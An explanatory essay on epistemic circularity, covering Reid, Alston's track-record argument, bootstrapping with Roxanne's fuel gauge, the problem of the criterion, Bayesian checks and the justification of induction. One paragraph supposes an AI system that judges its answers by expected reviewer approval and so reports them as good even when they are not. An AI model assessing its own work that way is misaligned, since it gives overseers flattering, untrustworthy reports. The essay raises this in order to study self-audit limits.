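# Epistemic circularity and the limits of an agent auditing its own starting assumptions

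## What an agent does when it audits its own starting assumptions

An argument for the reliability of a source of belief is epistemically circular when its premises come from that same source. For example, someone might trust her eyesight because it has served her well, and know that it has by looking. William Alston introduced the term in the 1980s, though ancient sceptics already knew the difficulty, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts. It arises whenever an agent attempts a self-audit, using its own reasoning to check whether its sources of belief, rules of inference or initial probabilities are faulty. The agent has to reason with something. If that includes the assumption it is examining, can it still find a fault in that assumption?

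Thomas Reid, the Scottish philosopher of common sense, thought we could not prove that our faculties as a whole are trustworthy. In a passage from 1785, which the website Early Modern Texts gives in modern English, he compared using reasoning to prove that reason is trustworthy with asking a man whether he is honest. An honest man and a liar will both say yes, so the inquirer learns nothing. Reid was thinking of Descartes, who had imagined that a malignant being might have given him deceptive faculties and who tried to remove the doubt by proving that a non-deceiving God exists. Descartes needed those same faculties to follow his proof. Reid added that even a mathematical demonstration that our faculties are truthful would not help, because we would have to trust them to judge it.

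Reid was more hopeful about checking single assumptions. In *Judgment*, he describes several ways to catch a false first principle, meaning a belief that people hold without deriving it from another. One can point out that a principle someone rejects stands on the same footing as others he accepts, as when a sceptic trusts consciousness but not memory. One can also suppose the principle is true and show that it leads to absurd consequences. Finally, one can consult other people. Even a mathematician who finds no flaw in his own proof gains or loses confidence when a competent friend examines it.

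An agent can compare principles and trace consequences without outside help, but both methods test some of its beliefs against others. If its assumptions are wrong but consistent with one another, it will find no contradiction and nothing will seem absurd to it. The friend can offer more if he does not share the mathematician's blind spots. He is then an independent check, meaning that his errors do not depend on the mathematician's. Reid gave great weight to the general agreement of mankind for a similar reason, though he allowed that it can mislead when the cause of an error is as widespread as the error itself.

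### Sources, rules and priors

An agent might audit a source of belief, a rule of inference, or a prior. A source of belief is a faculty or instrument that supplies beliefs, such as memory. An agent may ask whether the events it seems to remember mostly happened. A rule of inference, such as induction, permits a step from some beliefs to others. An agent may ask whether a long run of sunrises gives it any reason to expect another. A prior is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns before taking in a given body of evidence. A doctor who gives a disease one chance in a thousand before seeing any test result may ask whether that figure is right.

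Faults in an agent's sources, rules and priors cause different errors. A bad source supplies falsehoods even if the agent reasons perfectly, and a bad rule can lead the agent from true premises to false conclusions. A bad prior makes the agent misjudge the weight of evidence, even if the evidence is accurate and the arithmetic is correct. A *foundational prior* is any assumption that the agent uses to assess its other beliefs, whether or not it takes the form of a probability. The agent's *norms* are the standards by which it forms and assesses beliefs.

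This question has a practical form in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend. Suppose training leaves a system with the assumption that a good answer is one human reviewers would approve. When its developers ask it to check whether its answers are good, it judges them by the approval it expects. It finds them satisfactory, and would do so even if reviewers often approved bad answers. A system with mistaken assumptions about what is valuable or what counts as correct reasoning has the same problem, because it will use those assumptions to check them. The audit matters more if the system can rewrite itself or design a successor, because the result then helps determine which assumptions are passed on.

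### Logical, epistemic and rule circularity

The simplest circular argument includes its conclusion among its premises. Lemos (2005), in *Epistemology, Circularity in*, gives the pattern "p; q; r; therefore p". An argument with this *logical circularity* cannot add support for p. The reasoner needs justification for p before he can use it as a premise, and repeating p as the conclusion adds nothing to that justification.

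*Epistemic circularity* is harder to see because the conclusion does not appear among the premises. Alston's main example is a track-record argument, which infers from a list of true perceptual beliefs that sense perception is reliable. The obvious way to establish that those beliefs were true is to perceive again, and a person cannot suppose herself justified in accepting the premises unless she somehow assumes the conclusion. Alston therefore located the circle in how someone uses the argument. A driver can list her fuel gauge's successes without circularity if she checks the readings against a dipstick, but not if she relies on the gauge itself to determine how much fuel there was, even though the two lists may be identical.

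*Rule circularity* occurs when an argument's step from premises to conclusion uses the rule the argument is supposed to support. For example, someone might argue that inferences from past to future will continue to succeed because they have usually succeeded before. Memory and written records may establish the premise, but the argument still infers the future from the past. A person who doubts induction can therefore accept every premise about past successes without accepting the conclusion, whereas a person who doubts perception will not accept the premises of Alston's argument.

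Lemos distinguishes two charges of circularity against Descartes. The more serious is that Descartes seems to have held that he had to be certain of a non-deceiving God before he could be certain of what he clearly and distinctly perceived, and also the reverse. If so, he could be certain of neither. The milder charge is that he used particular clear and distinct perceptions as premises for the principle that all such perceptions are true. This is epistemic circularity, and philosophers still dispute whether it is a vice.

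Ernest Sosa argues that epistemic circularity need not be vicious, because at some point nobody can avoid it. An agent can check its eyes by touch, but it can then question touch, and if it keeps questioning, it will have to rely on something it has already questioned. Suppose that all of an agent's ways of forming beliefs, taken together, are the most reliable it could have, and that the agent describes them correctly and believes they are reliable. That belief must itself come from those ways of forming beliefs, and Sosa asks what the agent could do to improve its position.

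This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that such a belief must be defective. It is less helpful to an agent in the middle of an audit, because it only supposes that W is reliable. Sosa grants that a person can have a coherent but false view of his own sources. He thinks the better-placed person's view is superior because reliable sources produced it, but the person with the false view will also believe that reliable sources produced his.

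### The problem of the criterion

One might try to keep epistemic circularity out by requiring an agent to establish that a source is reliable before it uses the source. The requirement leads to an ancient puzzle, the problem of the criterion, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reduces to two premises about any source K:

1. Nobody can know that a belief from K is true without first knowing that K is reliable.
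2. Nobody can know that K is reliable without first knowing, of some of the beliefs it supplies, that they are true.

Together they block all knowledge of reliability. To know that K is reliable, the agent must already know that some of K's deliverances are true, and to know that, it must already know that K is reliable. Using another source to confirm K's deliverances only postpones the problem. Premise 1 applies to the new source too, so that source needs another to confirm it, and an agent with finitely many sources must eventually reuse one. Its reasoning is then logically circular, although it brought in the other sources to avoid epistemic circularity.

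The way out is to give up or weaken a premise. Many contemporary philosophers reject premise 1 and hold that a source can yield knowledge before anyone knows it is reliable, but this readmits epistemically circular arguments. Coherentists, who hold that beliefs gain their standing by fitting together in a system, in effect delete the word "first", so that the agent comes to know K's deliverances and K's reliability at the same time. James Van Cleve objects that the agent may still go through the same reasoning as before. Reid in effect rejects premise 2. He holds that we know directly, by common sense, that our faculties are reliable. But common sense is then itself a source, and an agent that asks how it knows common sense is reliable can only consult common sense.

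Roderick Chisholm, who did most to revive the problem of the criterion in the twentieth century, framed it as two questions: what do we know, and how are we to decide whether we know? A *particularist* starts from particular things she thinks she knows and works out the criteria from them. A *methodist* starts from a criterion and uses it to settle particular cases. A *sceptic* holds that nobody can answer either question because each needs an answer to the other first. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* explains that all three beg the question, because each assumes something the others dispute. The sceptic's assumption that neither question has an independent answer is as unsupported as the rest. Chisholm conceded that "the problem of the criterion has no solution", but he chose particularism because it at least allows inquiry to proceed.

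Whether an agent starts from particular judgements (particularism) or from a general criterion of knowledge (methodism) affects which errors a self-audit can correct. A particularist agent will reject a bad criterion when it conflicts with judgements the agent is sure of, but if those judgements are wrong, it will reject good criteria too. A methodist agent can reject many confident mistakes if its criterion is good, but it will reject knowledge if the criterion is bad. Chisholm made this objection to the empiricism of Locke and Hume.

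An agent that audits its own starting assumptions faces a more general difficulty about giving reasons. Sextus Empiricus, who probably lived in the second or third century CE according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sextus Empiricus* (2014), wrote the fullest surviving account of the ancient sceptics who pressed this difficulty. His *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* lists five "modes" that lead a person to suspend belief: discrepancy, infinite regress, relativity, hypothesis and circular reasoning. When someone keeps asking for a reason, only three things can happen. Each reason may call for another without end (regress), the reasons may return to an earlier claim (circular reasoning), or the speaker may stop at something he simply assumes (hypothesis). No finite agent can complete an infinite series of checks, so an actual self-audit ends in a circle or at an unargued starting point.

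Some philosophers have defended starting points that are accepted without argument. Ludwig Wittgenstein compared certain propositions to hinges, which must stay in place for the door of inquiry to turn, and suggested that we neither know nor justify them. Crispin Wright holds that we have an *entitlement* to such propositions, a kind of warrant that requires no evidence, because refusing to take anything for granted would end in paralysis. Duncan Pritchard replies that this shows only that trusting our sources is practical, not that they are reliable. His objection is especially strong for a self-audit, because an agent with faulty sources has the same practical need to trust them and could claim the same entitlement.

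### How a Bayesian agent updates

Philosophers and statisticians often represent an agent's opinions as probabilities. A *Bayesian* agent starts with a prior probability for a hypothesis and revises it as evidence comes in. The revision depends on the *likelihoods*, which are the probabilities of the evidence if the hypothesis is true and if it is false. The result is the *posterior* probability. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, Bayes' theorem gives

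P(H | E) = P(E | H) P(H) / [P(E | H) P(H) + P(E | not-H) P(not-H)]

where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E.

Suppose an employer thinks there is a 0.8 probability that her bookkeeper is honest. She compares his accounts with the bank's records. Because honest people make mistakes, she expects a mismatch with probability 0.05 if he is honest, and with probability 0.8 if he is not. The records do not match. Her posterior probability that he is honest is (0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2) = 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.2. If the records had matched, the same calculation would have raised her probability to 0.95.

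If she asks him whether he is honest, he will almost certainly say yes whether he is or not. If both likelihoods are taken as 1, her posterior stays at 0.8. This calculation expresses Reid's comparison numerically, because evidence that is equally probable whether or not a hypothesis is true cannot change a Bayesian agent's confidence in it.

The theorem calculates the posterior from the probabilities the employer started with, but it doesn't test them. If she had the likelihoods the wrong way round, and expected a mismatch with probability 0.8 from an honest man and 0.05 from a dishonest one, the same mismatch would raise her confidence that he is honest to 0.64 / 0.65, or about 0.98, even though she updated correctly. She assigned the likelihoods before she saw the evidence, so they are part of her prior in the broad sense, along with the initial 0.8. A mistake in them can make evidence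 against a belief look like evidence for it.

### Axioms, proof, consistency and soundness

Logicians study a stricter kind of reasoner called a formal system. It has a precise language, a set of *axioms*, which are sentences accepted without proof, and rules for deriving further sentences. A *proof* is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. The system proves a sentence if some proof ends with it.

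A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. It is *sound* if everything it proves is true. A sound system must be consistent, because a sentence and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system may not be sound. For example, the axioms "all swans are white" and "there is a swan in the park" never lead to a contradiction, and together they prove "there is a white swan in the park". If the only swan in the park is black, that conclusion is false.

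Consistency and soundness require different checks. An agent can discover that its system is inconsistent by deriving a contradiction, but failing to find one after a long search does not show that the system is consistent, since a contradiction may lie further on. To discover that a consistent system is unsound, the agent has to compare what the system proves with the facts, because comparing its theorems only with one another will not reveal a counterexample such as a black swan.

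A system's proof of its own consistency gives an agent no evidence that the system is consistent. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every sentence, so an inconsistent system proves everything its language can express, including, if the language is rich enough, the statement that the system is consistent. Löb's theorem further limits what a system can prove about the soundness of its own proofs.

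## Testing a source of belief against its own record

An agent can test whether a source of belief is reliable by checking how often the source has been right. People judge weather forecasters this way, by comparing their forecasts with the weather. The comparison is harder when the agent can learn the facts only through the source it is testing. *Epistemic Circularity* (Alston, 1986) examines this problem for sense perception.

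### Alston's track-record argument

When Alston calls perception reliable, he means that the beliefs people form from sense experience, in the usual way and in the situations they normally meet, are or would be mostly true. Perception can be reliable in this sense even if it would fail in a world run by a deceiving demon. The argument for its reliability goes like this:

1. At one time, someone formed the perceptual belief that p₁, and p₁ was true.
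2. At another time, someone formed the perceptual belief that p₂, and p₂ was true.
3. The list continues through a large and carefully chosen sample, in which 97 per cent of the beliefs turn out to be true.
4. Therefore, sense experience is a reliable source of belief.

The last step is an ordinary inductive generalisation. The difficulty is in the second half of each premise, which states that the belief was true. Suppose a woman believes, from looking, that there is a goldfinch outside her kitchen window. Alston asks how he could tell that she is right. He could look for himself or send someone else to look. He could set up a camera, but then somebody would have to look at the photograph. Even if ecology became exact enough to calculate where the bird must be, as astronomers calculated Neptune's position before anyone had seen it, ecologists would have needed observations to build and apply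 the theory. We also rely on perception if we argue that it is reliable because it helps us predict and control events, or because different observers usually agree. We find out whether a prediction came true by looking, and whether other observers agree by listening to them.

Alston suspects that there is no non-circular argument that perception is reliable, though he does not claim to have ruled out every one. He calls a source *basic* if any otherwise good argument for its reliability must use premises from that source. He thinks memory, introspection and reasoning are probably basic too.

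Alston holds that a track-record argument can justify the belief that perception is reliable, because a person does not need justification for that conclusion before she can have any for the premises. On his view, someone has justification for believing that there is a tree in front of her if it looks to her as if there is one and she has no strong reason to think otherwise. She can therefore have justified premises first and reach a justified conclusion from them by induction. In trusting her eyes she behaves as if perception were reliable, which Alston calls assuming it "in practice", but she can do this without having any justification for the assumption.

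A critic might insist that the look of a tree can support a person's belief only if she also has a justified belief that looks are a good guide to trees. Alston replies that this demand has no natural stopping point. If the look needs the help of a second justified belief, then the two together should need the help of a third, that the combination is a good guide, and so on. Some condition has to be enough by itself, and Alston sees no reason why it should not be the first one, the look of the tree.

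This defence protects the person's justification but helps her less if she wants to inspect it. Suppose she asks whether she was really justified in believing her premises. To show that she was, she must appeal to the principle that looks can justify beliefs about trees. Alston holds, while admitting that this is controversial, that such a principle is true only if perception is reliable. She then has to use the reliability of perception as a premise in an argument for that same reliability, so her argument becomes logically circular. Alston concludes that nobody can defend every belief they rely on. She may be able to argue for any one assumption, but only by leaving others unexamined.

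### The crystal ball

By 1993 Alston was less satisfied with his argument. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he noticed that the same defence is available for any source. A fortune-teller could consult a crystal ball about distant events, then consult it again to check whether it was right, and so compile an excellent record for it. Her premises and conclusion are justified if crystal-ball gazing is reliable and unjustified if it isn't, but the argument looks exactly the same to her either way. Alston admitted that an argument of this kind offers her "a stone instead of bread", because she can't use it to find out which of her sources to trust.

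*Why Worry about Epistemic Circularity?* (Lynch and Silva 2016) traces the same worry through Alston's later work, where he wrote that circular arguments cannot be used to distinguish reliable ways of forming beliefs from unreliable ones. He did not withdraw the claim that the argument for perception can justify its conclusion. The two positions are compatible because a person can be justified without being able to tell that she is.

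Bondy and Delaplante (2011), in *Against epistemic circularity*, think Alston should have gone further and denied that such arguments ever justify anything. They compare them to someone with a heavy cold sniffing milk to find out whether it has gone off. He smells nothing sour, but he wouldn't have even if the milk were bad, so the sniff gives him no reason to think it is good. They also try to answer Alston on his own terms, arguing that trusting a source because of its own record is not a reliable habit, since many bad sources can produce records that make themselves look reliable.

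The strength of this second argument depends on how finely one sorts ways of forming beliefs. A defender of Alston could reply that trusting perception on its record and trusting a crystal ball on its record are separate habits, and that the first has an excellent success rate. But this helps someone choose between the two sources only if she already knows which one is good. If a self-audit is supposed to find faulty sources, it fails when a faulty source passes as easily as a good one, even if someone relying on the good source ends up with a justified belief.

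### Roxanne's fuel gauge

In 2000 Jonathan Vogel turned this discomfort into an objection to a theory of justification. Titelbaum restates his example in *Tell Me You Love Me*. A driver called Roxanne has a fuel gauge that works perfectly, but she has never checked it and has no reason to believe that it works or that it does not. One day she sees that the gauge reads "F" and concludes that the tank is full. From these two beliefs she deduces that the reading matched the contents of the tank on this occasion. She does the same on later days, whatever the gauge reads. Eventually she has a long list of matches and no mismatches, and she infers that the gauge is reliable.

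Vogel was arguing against reliabilism, which in its simplest form holds that a belief is justified if and only if a reliable process produced it. On this view, Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, so her beliefs about the reading are justified, and the gauge is reliable, so her beliefs about the tank are justified too. From these beliefs, she can conclude by deduction and induction that the gauge is reliable. If reliabilism is true, she seems to have learned this by staring at the gauge. Vogel called this procedure *bootstrapping* and considered it illegitimate.

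A reliabilist might blame the induction, so Titelbaum offers a version without it. Suppose Roxanne knows in advance that the gauge either always matches the tank or never does. She then needs only one reading to conclude that it always matches. She reads "F", concludes that the tank is full, deduces that the gauge matches this time, and rules out the possibility that it never does.

Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that his *problem of easy knowledge* affects not only reliabilism but any theory on which a source can give someone knowledge before she knows that the source is reliable. For example, some philosophers hold that knowledge depends on having good evidence. If they allow evidence to give a person knowledge before she knows that it is a good indication of the truth, she can then use Roxanne's method to establish that it is.

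Cohen's problem also arises without a record. *First Reflections on the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (McBride, 2017) discusses Cohen's example of a father and son in a furniture shop. The son wants a red table, but he worries that the one in front of them may be a white table with red lights shining on it. The father reasons that the table looks red, so it is red, and so it is not a white table under red lights. If he can know by looking that the table is red, and can know whatever he sees to follow from what he knows, then he has settled his son's worry without examining the lights, even though a white table under red lights would have looked the same.

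James Van Cleve accepts easy knowledge because he thinks we could not know anything without allowing it. If a source can give knowledge only to someone who already knows that it is reliable, he argues, the problem of the criterion leads to scepticism. Anyone who finds both easy knowledge and scepticism unacceptable needs to explain what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning without also ruling out knowledge from ordinary perception.

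### Where Roxanne's test goes wrong

Perhaps the only thing wrong with the reasoning is that it cannot persuade anyone who doubts the gauge, since a doubter will not accept Roxanne's beliefs about the tank and so will not accept the premises. James Pryor and Peter Markie have taken this view. In *Easy Knowledge*, Markie (2005) continues to hold that a source can yield knowledge before anyone knows it is reliable, and he also allows such knowledge to add up to inductive evidence. Lynch and Silva argue that persuading someone by reasons requires offering something she can recognise as a reason by her own standards. A circular argument cannot do this when the reliability of the source is what is in dispute.

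But Roxanne is not arguing with anybody. She does not know whether her gauge is reliable, and she does not seem to have found out by using her method. Alston thought a person could use a circular argument to move from relying on her senses in practice to believing explicitly that they are reliable. If the only defect of circular arguments were that they cannot convince opponents, Roxanne should be able to do the same with her gauge.

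Michael Bergmann thinks circular support for a source of belief is harmless if the person neither seriously doubts the source nor ought to, and that otherwise it fails. While a man suspects that his colour vision is faulty, he has no justification for believing that a tomato is red, and he cannot use beliefs of that kind to remove the suspicion. Bergmann's example of the mistake, which Bondy and Delaplante quote, is a juror who doubts whether a witness called Hank is trustworthy, then declares himself satisfied on hearing that Hank has claimed to be.

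Roxanne does not doubt her gauge either. She simply doesn't know whether it is reliable, so the diagnosis seems not to apply to her. Bergmann can reply that his definition covers people who *ought* to have doubts as well as those who have them, and a careful driver might be expected to withhold judgement about a gauge she has never tested. Applying the definition then depends on judging correctly when to doubt, and an agent with bad sources may be bad at that too.

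Titelbaum looks instead at what Roxanne could have predicted before she began. He calls an investigation of a claim *no-lose* if it meets three conditions:

1. Before the investigation, the agent has no justification for the claim.
2. She knows in advance that the investigation will not leave her with justification for denying the claim.
3. She knows in advance that if the claim is true, the investigation will leave her with justification for it.

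Titelbaum illustrates this with a king who has heard an unreliable rumour that a visiting jester is a great seducer. The king orders the jester, on pain of death, to spend the evening describing his conquests, telling true stories if he is a seducer and inventing convincing ones if he is not. The king therefore knows that he will hear convincing stories either way. Some theories imply that if the jester really is a seducer, the king learns this from the stories he ordered. Titelbaum finds this absurd and holds that a correct theory should not allow it, except in odd cases such as those involving memory loss. Roxanne is in the king's position if she understands her own method, because she knows that every reading will produce a match.

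Vogel had given a counterexample to a similar objection. If someone checks whether she is conscious, the check cannot come out negative, yet it seems a good way to know. Titelbaum replies that anyone in a position to plan the check already has justification for believing that she is conscious. The check is therefore not a no-lose investigation, which requires that the investigator lack this justification at the start.

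A theory of justification can avoid no-lose investigations if it implies that people who lack justification are always in a position to notice. If Roxanne's observations gave her no justification for trusting the gauge, she could then notice this, remember that a reliable gauge would have given her some, and infer that hers was unreliable. The test could therefore have counted against the gauge. Reliabilists cannot easily accept this solution, because they think her justification depends on whether the gauge is reliable, which she cannot see.

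According to Jonathan Weisberg, Roxanne goes wrong by inferring the contents of the tank from the gauge's readings and then using those conclusions as if they were further evidence. The readings alone do not make it any more likely that the gauge is reliable, and Weisberg holds that conclusions drawn from evidence cannot support a claim that the evidence itself does not support. Douven and Kelp (2013), in *Proper bootstrapping*, object that a blanket ban on such reasoning goes too far. They draw on an older debate in the philosophy of science to argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough to stop the argument against reliabilism.

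### How much a check is worth

We can use probabilities to compare Roxanne's test with better ones. Suppose her gauge shows only whether the tank is more than half full. The gauge is either reliable, and right 95 per cent of the time, or random, and right 50 per cent of the time. She thinks these are equally likely. She also thinks the tank is as likely to be above half as below it on any given day, because her brother drives the car or adds fuel before she looks (a detail borrowed from Titelbaum).

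She reads "above half", concludes that the tank is above half, and records a match. A reliable gauge and a random one would each give her a match with probability 1, so by Bayes' theorem her probability that the gauge is reliable stays at 0.5. The reading itself doesn't help either, since both kinds of gauge would show "above half" on about half of the days. Her probability would still be 0.5 after a thousand days, which bears out Weisberg's claim that the readings do not support the conclusion that the gauge is reliable.

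Now suppose she fits a second gauge, which is right 90 per cent of the time and makes its mistakes independently of the first. Two gauges for a yes/no quantity agree when both are right or both are wrong. If her own gauge is reliable, the probability of agreement is

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

and if it is random, the probability is 0.5. After one agreement, her probability that the gauge is reliable is

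0.86 / (0.86 + 0.5) ≈ 0.63.

Each further agreement, on a new day, multiplies the odds in favour of reliability by 0.86 / 0.5 = 1.72. Ten agreements raise the odds from even to about 227 to 1, a probability of more than 0.99. If the gauges instead disagreed on the first day, her probability would fall from 0.5 to 0.14 / (0.14 + 0.5), or about 0.22.

Before the first comparison, Roxanne expects agreement with probability 0.68 and disagreement with probability 0.32. Agreement would raise her confidence from 0.5 to 0.63, and disagreement would lower it to 0.22. The average of these two figures, weighted by the probability of each result, is 0.68 × 0.63 + 0.32 × 0.22, which equals her original 0.5 apart from rounding. The same is true of any test that a Bayesian agent can plan, so a test that cannot lower her confidence cannot raise it either. Titelbaum stated his conditions in terms of justification,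 but the arithmetic supports his complaint.

Ordinary knowledge about the tank can take the place of a second gauge. If Roxanne knows that the tank is above half on 90 per cent of days, a reliable gauge should show "above half" on 86 per cent of them and a random one on only 50 per cent, so her readings give her some evidence of whether the gauge is reliable. Bondy remarks in *Epistemic Circularity, Reliabilism, and Transmission Failure* that drivers get this sort of check without trying, because they see the needle fall as they drive and rise when they buy fuel. Roxanne's case is hard to imagine partly because we have to suppose that she has none of this information.

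The comparison relies on two assumptions that it cannot establish. One is that the errors are independent, since two gauges wired to the same faulty sensor may agree however bad they are. The other is the figure of 90 per cent, which Roxanne would need yet another source to check. She can use a dipstick to check a fuel gauge, but to check a basic source, in Alston's sense, she eventually has to rely on the source she is testing.

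### Random error and constant bias

An agent can still learn something by comparing a source's outputs with one another. Suppose Roxanne leaves the car parked overnight with the engine off and reads the gauge twice. The tank has not changed. A reliable gauge will give the same answer twice if it is right both times or wrong both times, which has a probability of

0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905.

A random gauge will agree with its first reading with a probability of only 0.5. One agreement raises her probability that the gauge is reliable from 0.5 to about 0.64, and one disagreement lowers it to about 0.16. This is a real test, but it relies on more than the gauge, because she has to remember the first reading and know that nobody has siphoned off the fuel.

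But suppose the gauge might also be wired backwards, so that it gives the wrong answer 95 per cent of the time. The table shows the probability of agreement in each kind of check.

| Check | Reliable gauge | Random gauge | Backwards gauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A reading against a belief formed from that reading | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two readings of an unchanged tank | 0.905 | 0.5 | 0.905 |
| The gauge against an independent gauge that is right 90 per cent of the time | 0.86 | 0.5 | 0.14 |

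A backwards gauge agrees with itself as often as a reliable one. If Roxanne gives each of the three possibilities a probability of one third and ten such pairs of readings all agree, the probability that the gauge is random falls to about 0.001, while the probabilities that it is reliable and that it is backwards each end at almost exactly a half. More pairs will not separate these two. A needle stuck at "above half" would agree with itself every time, which is more often than a reliable gauge would. But a single agreement with the independent gauge favours the reliable gauge over the backwards one by 0.86 to 0.14.

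Some philosophers hold that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. By this standard, she cannot learn that her eyes are reliable by using them if she would have trusted them even had they been unreliable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alvin Goldman suggested that the relevant possibility is that her eyesight is *randomly* unreliable. It would then give her many inconsistent beliefs, and she would stop trusting it. So perhaps she does know that her eyesight is reliable.

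Her eyesight might instead fail systematically. Her beliefs could then fit together well enough, and she would go on trusting her eyes. Philosophers who accept this standard for knowledge have to decide which kind of failure is the closer possibility. (They also have to answer Vogel, who has argued that the standard rules out some ordinary knowledge by induction.) An agent conducting an audit doesn't have to decide which failure is closer. Comparing a source's outputs with one another gives the agent a good chance of finding random error, but it will not reveal a constant bias that leaves the outputs consistent.

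### Trust without an independent check

If perception, memory and reasoning are basic sources of belief, nobody has an independent way to check all of them together. Philosophers disagree over what a person may reasonably believe about such sources.

Richard Fumerton thinks it obvious that nobody can use perception to justify the reliability of perception, or memory to justify the reliability of memory, and he rejects any theory that allows it. Sosna (2021) points out in *Epistemic circularity and non-inferential justification* that if every argument for a basic source is circular, it is hard to ban circular arguments without becoming a sceptic about whether our beliefs have justification. Someone who shares Fumerton's view can answer that circular arguments are still bad, even if rejecting them leads to scepticism. Bondy and Delaplante, who also reject circular arguments, admit that nobody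 has ruled scepticism out. That is a fair answer, but anyone who accepts it has to give up arguing for the reliability of basic sources.

Ernest Sosa tries to save track-record arguments by distinguishing two grades of knowledge. *Animal knowledge* is true belief from a reliable source. *Reflective knowledge* also requires a coherent view of one's own sources and why they are reliable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an objection from Cohen and Van Cleve that a person can acquire the second grade as easily as the first. She gains animal knowledge of her reliability from a track-record argument, which makes her view of herself coherent and so gives her reflective knowledge by the same steps that seemed too easy before. Sosa could reply that coherence is harder to achieve with some bad sources than with others. It is hard to form a coherent picture from randomly unreliable eyesight,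 though it may be easy to form one from eyesight with a constant bias.

Bergmann defends a view like Reid's, on which common sense supports the belief that our faculties, including common sense itself, are reliable. It is hard to see how this improves on the track-record argument. If we cannot establish a guru's reliability by checking his pronouncements with him, we presumably cannot establish it by hearing him say that he is reliable. Bergmann can reply that only the guru's circle is harmful, because we have good reason to doubt gurus and no comparable reason to doubt common sense. This reply works for people going about their ordinary business, but not for an agent that has suspended judgement about common sense in order to audit it, because by Bergmann's own account circular support fails once serious doubt has begun.

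If Wittgenstein was right that we do not know our hinge propositions, circular arguments cannot give us knowledge of reliability, because such knowledge is impossible. He may also have thought that hinges have no factual content and so are neither true nor false. But "sense perception is reliable" seems to be a factual claim, and it could surely be false. A defender can give up this part of the view and treat a hinge as something we hold fixed in one inquiry and question in another. Alston attributes a position of this kind, called contextualism, to the pragmatists C. S. Peirce and John Dewey. An agent that followed it could examine many of its assumptions in turn, but would always be relying on some of the others.

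Crispin Wright agrees that hinges can be true or false, and holds that we are entitled to accept some of them without evidence. This lets him treat Roxanne's gauge differently from her eyesight. As Titelbaum explains, she gets no free warrant for the gauge, so on Wright's view she needs evidence that it is reliable before she can use its readings to learn about the tank. She has warrant for trusting perception from the start, so an investigation of perception cannot meet the first condition for being no-lose. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty. If an entitlement requires no evidence, what stops someone who has one from also acquiring evidence by running the track-record argument? Wright could answer, as in the gauge example, that a record adds nothing to the person's existing warrant if it would have looked the same whether or not the source was reliable. This would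 not answer Pritchard's complaint that the entitlement is only practical.

In 1993 Alston defended trust in our sources of belief on openly practical grounds. He argued that we cannot investigate anything without some way of forming beliefs, and that giving up the ways we have would be extremely difficult, if possible at all. Any replacements would also lack a non-circular defence, so we have no reason to switch. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes, a sceptic can accept all of this. She may agree that it is sensible to rely on our eyes and still deny that we have any reason to think the resulting beliefs are true. By 2005 Alston had dropped the argument and settled for a form of contextualism inspired by Wittgenstein, without saying what entitles us to trust our sources. It is not clear how this differs from trusting them blindly. His 1986 paper contains a possible reply.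 Alston complained there that contextualists attend only to the activity of justifying beliefs, and forget that a person can have justification without ever having produced an argument. If her sources are in fact good, she may have justified beliefs about them even though she cannot defend those beliefs without circularity, but a fortune-teller could say the same about her crystal ball.

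## Justifying a rule of inference by using the rule

An agent whose sources of belief are accurate still needs rules for drawing conclusions from those beliefs. In the eighteenth century, David Hume asked what justifies induction, the step from observed cases to unobserved ones. In *The Problem of Induction*, Wesley Salmon illustrates the question with someone who has drawn several black balls from an urn and found that all of them tasted of liquorice. Does she have any reason to expect the remaining black balls to taste of liquorice rather than, say, quinine?

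Her reason would have to be a deductive or an inductive argument. A deductive argument guarantees its conclusion if its premises are true, but the flavours of the balls she has tasted don't guarantee anything about the balls still in the urn. She could add the premise that balls of the same colour in this urn always have the same flavour. But that premise is partly about balls she hasn't tasted, so she would need a reason to believe it too. An inductive argument would rely on the kind of inference she is trying to justify. Salmon points out that the same dilemma applies to elaborate scientific reasoning, because any theory that makes predictions goes beyond the observations that support it.

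### Induction and counter-induction

Several twentieth-century philosophers thought that induction could support itself after all. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Induction* lists Richard Braithwaite (1953), Max Black (1958) and James Van Cleve (1984) among them. Black considered this rule:

*Most As examined in a wide variety of conditions have been B. So, probably, the next A will be B.*

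He then applied the rule to its own record. Most past uses of the rule with true premises have led to true conclusions, so the next use probably will too. This argument is rule-circular but not logically circular, a distinction Braithwaite drew. A reliabilist can add that if induction is in fact reliable, someone who reaches this conclusion by induction is justified in believing it, because they reached it by a reliable process.

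Salmon objects that a bad rule can be defended in the same way. A *counter-inductor* expects the opposite of what has usually happened. His rule is:

*Most As examined in a wide variety of conditions have not been B. So, probably, the next A will be B.*

Suppose an inductor has used her rule 100 times and been right 90 times. She infers that her rule will probably succeed next time. A counter-inductor made the opposite prediction each time, so he was wrong 90 times. Because his rule has usually failed, he infers that it will probably succeed next time. Both start from true premises and follow their own rules correctly, but they disagree about the next case, so only one of them can be right.

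Suppose the inductor's probability that her rule will succeed next time equals its proportion of past successes, and the counter-inductor's equals his rule's proportion of past failures. Each then assigns a probability of 0.9 to their own rule succeeding next time. If the counter-inductor is wrong again, his rule has failed 91 times in 101 uses and his confidence in it rises to 0.901. If he is right, his confidence falls to 0.891. He would need more than 80 successes in a row before he expected his rule to fail.

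The inductor's test is better than Roxanne's test of her fuel gauge because it can have either result, whereas Roxanne's would have produced a match however inaccurate the gauge was. If the inductor's rule had been right only 10 times in 100, she would have expected it to fail next time. The counter-inductor's test can also have either result, but he mistakenly treats failure as a reason to use his rule. The philosopher David Lewis thought an inductive method should recommend itself over its rivals, but a method can do that and still be bad.

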